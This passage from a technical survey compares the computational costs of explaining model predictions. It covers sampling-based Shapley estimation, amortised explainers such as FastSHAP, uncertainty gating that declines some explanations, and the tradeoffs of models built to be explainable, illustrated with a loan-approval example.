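In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced it by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a large combination of words matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, records the language model's outputs and trains boosted trees to predict them. It then reads the combinations off the trees and keeps the strongest. About 200 were enough in their tests. Shapley values follow from these by a formula, which is easier than calculating them directly from the neural network.

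Training the trees takes time, so the speedup was smaller than the reduction in model calls. ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX with a small text model and five times faster with a larger image-and-text model. The advantage should grow with model size, since calls to a larger model take up more of the total time.

Butler and colleagues judged the explanations by how well they predicted the model's output when random words were hidden. ProxySPEX did 15–25% better on average than a linear method that scores words separately. The test uses only masked text, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

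Explaining a long input still takes considerable computing. Butler and colleagues tested between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n calls, or about 9,000 to 36,000 for a 500-word text. At one second per call, one explanation would take between 2.5 and 10 hours. The calls can run in parallel, so someone investigating a single important answer doesn't have to wait that long, but they still have to pay for every call.

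## Paying for explanations in advance

Sampling methods start from scratch for every input. A bank that has explained a million loan decisions does just as much work for the next one, even if the applicant closely resembles a thousand earlier applicants. An amortised explainer, a network that predicts attributions in a single pass, does most of its computing before anyone asks for an explanation.

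Training such a network on accurate Shapley values requires computing them for a large number of inputs, which is the computation the network is meant to avoid. Researchers have found ways to train with no precomputed values, or with inaccurate ones that take little compute.

### Training without targets

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, start from the weighted sum that KernelSHAP minimises. KernelSHAP solves it separately for each input. FastSHAP makes the scores φ the output of a network, and trains the network to make this error small on average over inputs x and random subsets S:

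( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i ∈ S} φᵢ(x) )²

Training draws the subsets in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. Suppose it draws income and debt for the loan applicant. Revealing both raises the score from 0.50 to 0.60, so their attributions should add up to 0.10. If the network predicts 0.14 for income and −0.10 for debt, the sum is only 0.04, and training pushes both numbers up, even though only the income figure is wrong. One subset isn't enough to tell which number is wrong, but training on other subsets that contain one column without the other corrects the mistake.

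As in KernelSHAP, the scores must also add up to the right total. FastSHAP can enforce this by dividing any shortfall equally among the columns. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values. They also prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible explainer outputs those values exactly.

By default, FastSHAP gets v(S) from a second network, trained to reproduce the model's outputs when some columns are hidden. This takes one call per subset and gives conditional values. FastSHAP was about as accurate with marginal values.

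On three tables of data with 12 to 96 columns, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model calls to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500. For photographs, exact Shapley values were out of reach, so Jethani and colleagues removed or kept the top-ranked regions and measured how often a classifier still gave the original answer. They used a classifier trained on partly hidden pictures, which reduces the trouble with altered inputs. These are the results for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

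| Method | Training, minutes | Explaining 1,000 images, minutes | Top regions removed (lower is better) | Top regions kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 146 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | none | 1,090 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP, conditional values | 73 | 586 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

FastSHAP makes up for its training time after explaining about 135 images if the alternative is ordinary KernelSHAP, and after about 560,000 if the alternative is Grad-CAM. Speed alone is therefore little reason to train an explainer when Grad-CAM would be good enough.

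### Learning from noisy targets

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary regression instead. It trains a network to predict the noisy scores that a sampling method gives after a brief run on each training input.

This works because of how squared error treats noise. Suppose a column's true Shapley value is 0.10, but a short run gives either 0.30 or −0.10 with equal probability. If the explainer predicts p, its average loss is

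½(p − 0.30)² + ½(p + 0.10)² = (p − 0.10)² + 0.04

The 0.04 comes from the noise and does not depend on the explainer. The loss is smallest at p = 0.10, the true value, even though every individual target was wrong.

If the short run is biased and gives 0.35 or −0.05, the best prediction becomes the average of these wrong answers, 0.15. The smallest possible loss is still 0.04, so the training loss doesn't reveal the bias. Training on more data brings the explainer's prediction closer to 0.15 instead of correcting it.

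Covert and colleagues put this into a general bound. Let L̃ be the loss on noisy targets, L the loss against the true values, N the noise and B the squared bias:

(√(L̃ − N) − √B)² ≤ L ≤ (√(L̃ − N) + √B)²

When B is zero, L equals L̃ − N, so reducing L̃ also reduces L. When training on noisy targets reaches its optimum, L̃ equals N and the remaining error is exactly B. Noise still slows training, and enough of it can make training fail.

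Each training input usually has only one noisy target, so training averages the noise across similar inputs. A target that is too high for one applicant offsets one that is too low for a similar applicant. An unusual applicant has few similar applicants in the training data, so the noise is less likely to cancel.

Covert and colleagues tested the method on about 9,500 Imagenette pictures, each divided into 196 patches. They ran KernelSHAP with 512 subsets per picture and trained an explainer on the resulting rough scores. The explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 subsets, roughly 40 times as many. Fifty rounds of training took only as much computation as 183 more subsets per picture. With total computation held equal, the explainer was more accurate than KernelSHAP even when there were just 250 pictures to explain, so training one can save computation even without any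 new inputs.

They also tried SGD-Shapley, a sampling method known to be biased. Its estimates often had the lowest squared error of the three methods they compared, but the explainer trained on them was less accurate than the estimates themselves on all four measures. Training on the most accurate low-compute estimates can therefore be a mistake if they are biased.

This approach works better with Shapley values than with LIME scores. LIME scores vary widely in size from picture to picture, and the few large ones dominate the squared error. The explainer reduced that error but ranked the patches worse than its targets did. Rescaling each target helped somewhat but introduced a small bias.

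With the same amount of computation, stochastic amortisation and FastSHAP were about equally accurate on these pictures, though FastSHAP was slightly ahead at the largest amount tested. Stochastic amortisation is simpler to set up and can be trained on targets from any unbiased estimator.

### When the investment pays off

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, give costs for a larger project. They used KernelSHAP with 500 altered copies to explain all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures for a vision transformer. One explanation took 0.257 seconds, so the full set took 91.4 hours on one graphics processor, by extrapolation. Training took another 9.0 hours. The break-even point is the number of KernelSHAP explanations that the same time would have bought:

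(91.4 + 9.0) × 3,600 / 0.257 ≈ 1.41 million

The targets account for 1.28 million of that total, and training adds the equivalent of about 126,000 more explanations. A faster version of KernelSHAP would also compute the targets faster, so only the training figure would change. If batching made KernelSHAP five times as fast, the break-even point would rise to about 1.91 million.

Using fewer targets would lower it much more, to about 136,000 with 10,000 targets and the same nine hours of training. But an explainer trained on so few images might not work as well on other kinds of images.

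A service that explains a million predictions a day would recover the full 100 hours in a day and a half, but a researcher who wants to explain only 5,000 test pictures would spend more time than they saved.

### When the model keeps changing

The calculation assumes that the model being explained stays the same. Suppose a company explains 100,000 predictions a day and has to rebuild the explainer whenever it updates the model.

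| Model updated | Explanations per version | KernelSHAP, processor-hours | New explainer, processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100,000 | 7 | 100 |
| Every week | 700,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Every 30 days | 3 million | 214 | 100 |
| Every year | 36.5 million | 2,606 | 100 |

Weekly updates make the explainer twice as expensive as KernelSHAP. It starts to save computation only if each version lasts more than two weeks.

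The company could keep using the old explainer after changing its model, but the explanations would describe the old model. If the bank halved the weight on debt, an explainer trained before the change would still output −0.10 for the applicant's debt when the correct value was −0.05.

Yoshikawa and colleagues found a way to update that takes less compute. They fine-tune two copies of the same network on ImageNet, one only to classify and the other to classify and output scores that match the KernelSHAP targets. They subtract the first copy's weights from the second's and call the result an explainability vector. They then add 0.7 times this vector to the weights of another classifier, which lets it produce a score for each patch in the same pass as its prediction. Adding the vector takes 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor.

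On ten new datasets, the rank correlation between the patch scores and KernelSHAP's rose from −0.145 to 0.200. Training on KernelSHAP scores for each dataset gave a correlation of 0.242. These correlations are low partly because the reference scores are noisy. A separate KernelSHAP run with 1,000 altered copies, twice as many as the reference used, had a correlation of only 0.134 with the reference.

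The method works only for models fine-tuned from the same starting network with the same kind of frozen final layer. It also changes the model being explained, so a bank whose regulator has approved one exact model could not use it. Average accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.6%.

### Language models

Yang and colleagues, who measured how much KernelSHAP's rankings vary between random seeds, also trained an explainer for text. They computed scores from 25 sampled orders for 25,000 Yelp reviews and trained a copy of BERT to predict those scores. About 5,000 reviews were enough for good results. The table shows how well each method's rankings matched the 25-order scores.

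| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |

On Yelp, the explainer beat KernelSHAP run with 2,000 subsets and took under 0.05 seconds per review, less than a six-hundredth of the time. Computing 5,000 targets at 184 seconds each takes 255 hours, so the explainer would save time over that version of KernelSHAP only after about 27,500 reviews, not counting the training itself. On MNLI, where it had fewer than 10,000 training examples, it did clearly worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets.

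Yang and colleagues blame FastSHAP's poor result on memory limits, which restricted them to small batches and 32 subsets per text. The number of subsets can't be the whole reason, because Covert and colleagues also used 32 and FastSHAP did well on their photographs.

A trained explainer always produces the same explanation for the same text, but chance affects its training. When Yang and colleagues retrained the explainer on the same Yelp data with different random seeds, the resulting explainers' rankings had a correlation of 0.76 with each other.

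Large language models make the initial computation much larger. Computing 5,000 targets for thousand-word prompts, with 50 sampled orders each and one second per call, would take almost eight years on one machine. Sampling a single order per prompt would still give unbiased targets and would reduce this to 58 days. Covert and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the extra noise should average out, but their experiments used pictures with 196 patches, not prompts with a thousand words. The output to be explained would also have to be specified, because a language model can write almost anything, while a sentiment classifier has two possible answers.

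### Feature dictionaries as an investment

Most of the computation for a feature dictionary is also done in advance, and the dictionary needs no Shapley targets because it learns from the network's own activations. At the speed Lim and colleagues reached when they retrained a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, training dictionaries for all 12 of the model's layers would take just under eight hours.

Labelling features can easily become the larger expense. Twelve dictionaries of 24,576 features contain about 295,000 features in total. If a language model reads 1,000 tokens of examples to label each one, it reads 295 million tokens. A model with 32 layers and 131,000 features per layer would require about 4.2 billion tokens, or $4,200 at one dollar per million. Checking the labels on new examples could double the cost. A developer can save most of this money by labelling features only when they appear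 in an explanation.

Tracing a computation takes additional compute for every new prompt. The researcher runs the prompt with transcoders in place of the feed-forward blocks and records which features are active. A backward pass from one feature then shows how much each earlier feature contributed to it. If 32 features are active at each of 100 tokens in each of 12 layers, there are 38,400 features to trace. Working back from the output through only the 500 most influential features takes 500 backward passes. By the rule that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, this is about as much computation as LIME with 1,000 altered copies, and someone still has to read the result.

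A dictionary also becomes less accurate as the data change. Lim and colleagues trained one on a small artificial network, then gradually rotated and rescaled the network's inputs. The dictionary's reconstruction error rose steadily with the size of the shift. Their proposed repair takes little compute, but someone first has to notice that the dictionary needs it.

### Fluent answers to unfamiliar inputs

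KernelSHAP runs the current model for every input it explains. It may create strange altered inputs, but its scores depend on the model's outputs for them. An amortised explainer may not run the model at all when explaining an input. It returns a complete set of scores for any input, with the same speed and format whether or not its training data included similar inputs.

For the applicant with an income of 900 thousand, the correct attribution to income is 8.6. An explainer trained on ordinary incomes might return 0.30, which looks far more plausible. If the other three scores are right, the total is 8.3 too low. FastSHAP's correction then adds 2.075 to each of the four scores, so age gets a score of about 2.1 even though the model gives it no weight. The scores now add up correctly, so checking the sum won't reveal the error.

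The shortfall before the correction would have been a useful warning, and computing it takes only the model's outputs for the full and the empty input. But a small shortfall is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because an explainer can give one column's credit to another and still get the total right.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that no single simplified explanation of a model can stay faithful under every distribution. In its theorem, an explanation matches the model well overall but is wrong in some rare region, and the distribution then shifts to make that region more common. The same arithmetic applies to a trained explainer. If it has an error of 1 for one applicant in a thousand and none for the rest, its average error is 0.001. If such applicants become a fifth of the total, the average error rises to 0.2, although neither the model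 nor the explainer has changed.

Few studies have tested amortised explainers directly on out-of-distribution data. Covert and colleagues found that their explainer worked well on images it had not seen, but those images came from the same dataset as the training images.

When Yang and colleagues tried their Yelp explainer on film reviews from SST, its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 0.37 to 0.04. These figures are differences in rank correlation with the 25-order scores. On Yelp, the explainer scored 0.61 and KernelSHAP scored 0.24 with 200 subsets. On SST, the explainer scored about 0.50 and KernelSHAP scored 0.46 with 100 subsets, though KernelSHAP took over 90 times as long. The film reviews were apparently much easier to explain, probably because they are shorter, yet the trained explainer did worse on them. Yang and colleagues advise against explaining predictions on unfamiliar data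 without checking the explanations.

In a broader test, Yoshikawa and colleagues trained a separate explainer on the ImageNet targets and used it, without further training, to explain classifiers for ten other datasets, so both the images and the classifiers were new to it. Its average rank correlation with KernelSHAP was 0.177, compared with 0.218 for explainers trained on each dataset. Agreement on the single most important patch fell more, from 25.0% to 9.7%. The comparison is rough because the explainers trained on each dataset also had a final layer that could adapt.

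On removal tests, this explainer beat random scores in 38 of 40 comparisons. Both failures were on satellite photographs, where KernelSHAP beat random scores on all four tests. Satellite photographs are probably among the least like ImageNet's, so one would expect the explainer to be more likely to fail on them.

Another of their experiments suggests why rankings hold up better than the top patch when the data changes. They shuffled the KernelSHAP maps between ImageNet pictures, so that each picture had another's explanation, and built a new explainability vector from the shuffled maps. The new vector gave 96% of the original's improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of its improvement in finding the top patch. Much of what the vector adds is therefore a general pattern, perhaps a bias towards the middle of the picture, that doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

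The rest does depend on the model. Yoshikawa and colleagues made pictures that each contained a handwritten digit and an item of clothing, and added the same vector to a digit classifier and a clothing classifier. For the digit classifier, 57% of the top patches were on the digit, and for the clothing classifier, 92% were on the clothing. If the maps did not depend on the model, they would have been the same for both classifiers.

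### Learning to predict the model's errors

*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020; published at a conference in 2021) introduces PRoFILE, a trained explainer designed for unfamiliar data. PRoFILE trains a small extra network alongside the model to estimate how wrong the model's prediction is, rather than to predict attributions. This loss estimator takes activations from several of the model's layers as input and doesn't need the right answer after training.

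To explain a prediction, PRoFILE hides one column at a time and compares the estimates:

importance of column j = estimated loss without j − estimated loss with every column

If the estimated loss is 0.2 for the full application, 0.9 without income and 0.3 without debt, income has an importance of 0.7 and debt 0.1. With 20 columns, this takes 21 passes through the model and its estimator, far fewer than sampling requires.

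Only the order of the estimates matters for ranking columns, so one version of the training compares pairs of inputs and penalises the estimator for giving the lower estimate to the input with the larger true loss. The other version runs the model several times with random parts switched off, and trains the estimate to stay within the resulting range of losses. Thiagarajan and colleagues argue that ranking losses is easier than measuring uncertainty accurately.

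In three tests, they trained on one kind of data and explained predictions on another: photographs with added corruption, handwritten digits from a different source, and artificial tables whose columns had changed in correlation or spread. They report more faithful explanations than existing methods, including on shifts where CXPlain, an earlier amortised explainer, failed. The estimated loss also rose steadily as the photographs became more corrupted, so it can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs, which FastSHAP has no built-in way to do.

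The evidence that PRoFILE's explanations are more faithful comes from removal tests, with their usual weaknesses. PRoFILE also measures something slightly different from an attribution, since it would give little importance to a column that raises a loan score without changing the prediction's accuracy. Because the estimator trains together with the model and affects its weights, a bank can't add it to a model already in use without retraining. The estimator learns only from familiar data, so its warnings could also fail on a shift unlike any that Thiagarajan and colleagues tried.

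## Choosing which predictions to explain

A bank can use a trained explainer for some predictions and a slower sampling method for others, or leave some unexplained, but it needs a rule for choosing. The choice is difficult because people tend to want explanations for the predictions that are hardest to explain.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, reports that people tend to ask about events they consider abnormal or unexpected. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, argue that non-expert users of AI likewise usually ask why when the output surprises them. According to *Questioning the AI* (2020), explanations are critical when people see disagreeable, unexpected or unfamiliar output.

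People may need an explanation even when a prediction doesn't surprise them. In an example from *Questioning the AI*, a supply manager who already believes a shipment will be late still needs to know the cause, because a phone call might fix a small problem but not the weather. Surprised users also don't always ask for an explanation. Some participants in the user study *EUCA* (2021) were so sure of their own judgement that a surprising prediction would have made them lose trust in the AI without checking its explanation.

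A prediction can also surprise a user when the input resembles the model's training data. The classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf would surprise the dog's owner, but it had learned to associate snow with wolves. A rule that selects inputs unlike the training data may miss such cases.

A good explanation is likely to take more computation when the input really is unfamiliar, because trained explainers are least reliable on such inputs and the bank would have to fall back on sampling. The bank can either use the extra computation or decline to explain those predictions.

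### How uncertainty gating works

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) proposes estimating the model's epistemic uncertainty about an input before computing any explanation. The system explains the prediction if the uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise either declines to explain it or switches to a more thorough explanation method.

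For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the uncertainty is the variance of the trees' predictions. If three trees predict approval probabilities of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71 for an applicant, the variance is 0.00007, whereas predictions of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 give a variance of 0.087. A neural network has no trees, so Mikriukov and colleagues run it 50 times with random parts switched off. For boosted trees, they train a separate random forest on the same data and use its uncertainty instead.

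Let m be the number of model calls for the uncertainty estimate, d the number for one explanation and ν the share of inputs that the system declines. The cost relative to explaining everything is

q = m/d + (1 − ν)

With m = 50, d = 5,000 (the number of altered copies they used for LIME) and ν = 0.5, q is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. The saving comes entirely from not computing explanations for the declined inputs. Declining half the inputs at random would give a q of 0.50, so the extra 0.01 is the computation used to choose that half better.

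The check saves computation only if ν is larger than m/d. Integrated Gradients with 20 steps takes about as much computation as 60 plain calls, so with m = 50 and half the inputs declined, q would be 1.33, and explaining every input would take less computation. A random forest already computes each tree's answer when it makes a prediction, so the check adds almost no computation.

### Stability after declining half

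Mikriukov and colleagues tested the gate on tables of wine, bean and rice data. They added random noise at ten strengths to 500 inputs from each table and compared the ranking of columns before and after. They scored stability with Kendall's τ, which is the share of column pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

| Data | Random forest, TreeSHAP: all explained | Half declined | Neural network, LIME: all explained | Half declined |
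|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |

The gate worked well on beans and rice and poorly on wine, where LIME's explanations became slightly less stable. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the uncertainty varies between inputs. If a model's uncertainty is about the same for every input, no threshold can separate good cases from bad. The forest's uncertainty had a standard deviation of 1.57 times its mean on beans but only 0.50 times on wine. A developer can check this ratio before computing any explanations.

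Part of the improvement may come from how the gate was tested. The gate measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs, so it could raise the average by declining the noisiest copies. A separate test avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty on the clean inputs and then adding the same noise to all of them. Inputs with high uncertainty still had much less stable explanations, so the effect is real. The correlation of −1.0 that Mikriukov and colleagues report for pictures of tomato leaves is weaker evidence. It is calculated from averages at seven noise levels, and would be perfect whenever each increase in noise raises uncertainty and lowers stability.

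The gate also declines many explanations that would have been stable. Mikriukov and colleagues count an explanation as stable if τ is at least 0.7, and their figures imply that about 81 of every 100 bean explanations pass. If the gate declines 50, nearly all of the remaining 50 are stable, but so are 31 of the 50 it declined. Declining only 30 is a better tradeoff on these data, because about 69 of the remaining 70 are stable and only 12 stable explanations are lost.

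### Whether more computation would help

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the same results support sending uncertain inputs to a slower method, but they did not test this, and the TreeSHAP half of their evidence counts against it. The TreeSHAP values change because the forest uses different columns when noise alters the input. Sampling error can't be the cause, because TreeSHAP computes exact values for the forest. Any slower method that is faithful to the forest would therefore show the same change.

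Some of LIME's instability comes from sampling, and using more altered copies of the input would reduce it. Extra computation can remove an explanation method's own noise, but it can't make an erratic model consistent. Before switching to a slower method, a developer could run the current one twice on the same input. If the two explanations differ, more samples should help. If they match but change when the input changes slightly, the model is the more likely cause.

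### Whether the gate selects faithful explanations

Mikriukov and colleagues also claim that explanations of low-uncertainty predictions are more faithful. They took the 50 inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 chosen at random, and replaced the one to five columns that SHAP ranked highest for each input with the median value from the training data. The output changed much more for the low-uncertainty inputs, which they take as evidence that SHAP had found the columns that mattered.

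The explanation of a confident prediction may score higher simply because the output can change more. Suppose a linear model outputs the log-odds of approval. Income adds 3 to one applicant's log-odds and 0.3 to another's, compared with an applicant of median income, and is the most important column for both. An explanation that reports these numbers is exactly right for both applicants. But the test replaces income with the median and squares the change in output, so the first applicant's explanation scores 9 and the second's scores 0.09, a hundred times less.

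Low uncertainty is closely related to high confidence in a random forest. If every tree votes either 0 or 1, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p), where p is the forest's probability. That is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The gate would then just select confident predictions.

Removing randomly chosen columns from the same inputs would help settle the matter, as it did for reviews from unfamiliar sources. The main test doesn't include this comparison, because its "random" group consists of random inputs, not random columns. The rice data have only seven columns, so removing any five might change a confident prediction a lot.

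*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is general. It compares two linear models that each take four inputs and output 1. The inputs' true contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Comprehensiveness, the average fall in output as the inputs are removed with the largest contribution first, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, although both explanations are perfect. On short reviews, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another.

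Their remedy is to find the best and worst possible scores for each model and input, and report where the explanation falls between them:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Trying every order is feasible for a table with seven columns, and Edin and colleagues give a faster approximate search for longer inputs. They list Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests on unfamiliar reviews and Hase and colleagues' comparison of training methods among the studies this affects. Chrysostomou and Aletras's random rankings give a lower reference score for each dataset but no upper one.

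Mikriukov and colleagues tested faithfulness a second way by adding columns of pure noise to the data and retraining the models. SHAP attributed more of the prediction to the noise columns when uncertainty was high. But a model can learn to use noise columns by accident, and if it did, those attributions were correct. The evidence supports using the gate to find predictions with stable explanations, but it doesn't establish that SHAP describes those predictions more faithfully.

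### Whether uncertainty is the right signal

A forest's uncertainty can also be low for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the bank uses a random forest to gate its linear loan model, and an applicant earns 900 thousand. Every tree puts this applicant among its highest earners, so the trees may agree closely and the gate would let the application through, even though the loan model returns the impossible score of 9.1. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the forest measures the uncertainty of a different kind of model from the one being explained, and may be unreliable where the two disagree.

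Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, tested directly whether confidence and familiarity identify good explanations. They scored each signal by how well it ranks good explanations above bad ones, with 0.5 for guessing. On three of their five datasets, the results were:

| Signal | Breast cancer surgery | Sleep recordings | Adult income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the prediction | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
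| Closeness to the training data | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| REX | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

On the sleep recordings, more confident predictions usually had worse explanations. The paper's own method, REX, is a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad explanations. Its inputs are the attributions and measurements of their faithfulness and stability.

The researchers counted an explanation as good if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and they simulated the plausibility judgements from lists of columns that ought to matter. They also had people rate 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal. Confidence scored 0.46, closeness to the training data 0.39 and REX 0.64. These ratings measure only plausibility, and neither confidence nor closeness to the training data is quite the epistemic uncertainty that Mikriukov and colleagues use. The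 results count against treating low uncertainty as a sign of a good explanation in general, but they don't refute the link between uncertainty and stability.

REX needs people to label explanations, and the football study took 5,250 ratings. It also computes the explanation before judging it, so it saves no computation. And because it learns what people find plausible, it could reject the heat map that correctly shows a wolf classifier relying on snow. Hiding only the explanation would then hide evidence that the model is bad. Stradiotti and colleagues avoid this by also withholding the prediction and passing the case to a person.

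### Spending more where the explainer is weak

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes et al.) uses two methods to estimate how wrong the trained explainer is likely to be, rather than how uncertain the model is. One method trains 20 copies of the explainer from different random seeds and measures how much their scores vary. The other trains a small network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and those from a sampling method.

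The user chooses a share α of inputs that will keep the fast explanation. The rest get a blend of the fast explanation and a sampled one:

λ × fast explanation + (1 − λ) × sampled explanation

Blending works because the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose the typical error is 0.06 for the fast explanation and 0.04 for the sampled one, and the errors are unrelated. Giving the fast explanation a weight of 0.31 reduces the typical error to 0.033. Monteiro Paes and colleagues group inputs by estimated error and choose the best λ for each group, using another sampling run as the reference.

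The method was tested on two tabular datasets and two language models, with about 1,000 test cases each. The figures below are the mean squared error of the trained explainer's scores, before any blending.

| Data | All inputs | The half it trusts most |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.014 | under 0.003 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | under 0.025 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | under 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | under 0.007 |

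The estimates identified bad explanations well on the income and toxic-text data, but less well on news. Blending the fast explanations with sampled ones helped most where sampling was inaccurate. On the news and toxic-text data, blending reduced the average error, while replacing the fast explanations with sampled ones increased it. On Yelp, improving the least trusted 20% of explanations raised the average rank correlation with the reference from 0.2 to just over 0.3, which is still low. Part of the remaining error probably comes from the reference, KernelSHAP with over 8,000 subsets, because its rankings for Yelp reviews vary considerably between runs.

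If a sampled explanation takes n calls and the user can afford an average of N, the smallest share that must keep the fast explanation is

α = (n + 1 − N) / n

For 50 sampled orders of 20 features, n = 1,001, so an average budget of 201 calls gives α = 0.80. A million explanations a day would then need about 23 machines instead of 116.

That budget assumes that new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If the data shift and 60% of inputs exceed the threshold instead of 20%, the average rises to about 602 calls, three times the budget. The bank could keep the share at 20%, but it would then use some fast explanations that it expects to be poor. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the method on shifted data, and the network that predicts the explainer's error could also fail on such data.

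Caching explanations also saves computation for new kinds of input. In *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, Singh and Roy (2026) store explanations and reuse one when a new input is similar to an earlier one and has the same prediction. Their system found a usable match for 72% of requests and cut the average wait from 68 to 42 milliseconds. When an unfamiliar input has no match, the system computes a new explanation, using a method that suits the request's limits on speed and fidelity. For the loan model that switches from age to debt at an income of 60, reuse would give a wrong explanation if the matched inputs fell on either side of 60. The system checks a stored explanation against the model's output on 15 altered inputs only if the model has changed.

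### Who each policy serves

Dhar and colleagues divide the people who use explanations into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects, who are affected by the decisions. They expect developers and validators to accept more computation for a deeper analysis, and operators and subjects to need fast explanations that take little computation.

Declining to explain some predictions does little harm to a developer who wants a thousand explanations to see what a model generally relies on. But the predictions that pass the gate will be the model's steadiest, and a developer looking for faults needs the ones it rejects. That developer can use the gate's uncertainty scores to choose which cases to examine first. An auditor who sees explanations only for the predictions that pass will get too favourable a picture of the model.

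A doctor who receives an alert about a patient can't wait 17 minutes for a low-noise Shapley estimate. A fast explanation with a clear warning at least gives the doctor something to check, so it is more useful than declining to explain the alert. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest showing the uncertainty beside each explanation for this reason.

Dhar and colleagues' description fits the needs of subjects less well. Someone whose loan application has failed needs an explanation that is easy to read, but it doesn't have to be quick to compute. If the letter goes out the next day, the bank has time for a slow method. The bank can also wait to compute an explanation until someone asks for one. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) criticises systems that deliver explanations whether or not anyone needs them. If 2% of a million applicants ask, the bank could use 500 sampled orders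 for each instead of 50 and still need only about 23 machines. Explaining only on request would be a poor rule where the law requires a reason for every refusal, and it helps only applicants who know they can ask.

Declining to explain a decision affects an applicant differently than a developer. The decision still stands, but the applicant has no stated reason to contest and doesn't know what to change. Some groups would also get fewer explanations than others. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applicants are self-employed and the training data includes few people like them. A gate that withholds 100 explanations might withhold them from 40 of the self-employed applicants and 60 of the other 950, which is 80% of one group and 6% of the other. Dhar and colleagues warn that the people a decision affects often get vaguer explanations than the people who build the system.

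*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would still tell such applicants something. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the system rejects the usual explanation and reports that "the model lacks training". When the model has seen plenty of similar cases but their outcomes were mixed, the system shows a counterfactual, which here means the most similar past case with a different outcome. The evidence for rejecting explanations consists mainly of two examples, the most uncertain case in a table of glass samples and the most uncertain picture in a set of handwritten digits. Still, the "lacks training" message is honest and gives the applicant grounds to ask for a human decision. It doesn't identify which facts led to the refusal, so it can't replace a reason when the applicant is owed one.

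If the model has seen too few similar applicants to support a stable explanation, its decision is doubtful too. Withholding both, as Stradiotti and colleagues propose, protects the applicant better than withholding only the explanation, but the formula for q omits the work of reviewing the withheld cases by hand. Withholding 100,000 of a million decisions a day saves about 12 of the 116 machines. Reviewing those cases at ten minutes each would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day.

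## Models built to be explainable, and what they give up

Choosing which predictions to explain matters only when explanations require separate computation. The bank's loan model needs no explanation method, because its weights give every column's contribution exactly. Developers have tried to build more powerful models that also need no separate explanation method. Critics often object that such models must give something up, but this objection combines three different drawbacks.

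### Accuracy, training and speed

An explainable model may be less accurate than the best unrestricted model, however long its developer trains it. To show that this gap exists, researchers have to train both kinds of model on the same data, tune them with equal care and compare them on data not used for training or tuning, preferably including some from a new source. If they tune a neural network carefully and a decision tree carelessly, the network's higher accuracy is weak evidence of a gap.

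An explainable model may also need more computation to reach the same accuracy as a standard model. Researchers can test this by comparing the total computation each model needs to reach a given accuracy, including any extra labels the explainable one requires. If a study trains both with the same amount of computation and the explainable model is less accurate, training it for longer might still close the gap.

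Finally, an explainable model may be slower to run, but a fair comparison includes the time for both the prediction and the explanation. If a network takes 0.01 seconds per prediction, explaining one prediction by sampling 50 Shapley orders of 20 features takes about 1,000 predictions, or 10 seconds. A model with built-in explanations could take one second per prediction and still be ten times faster when an explanation is needed.

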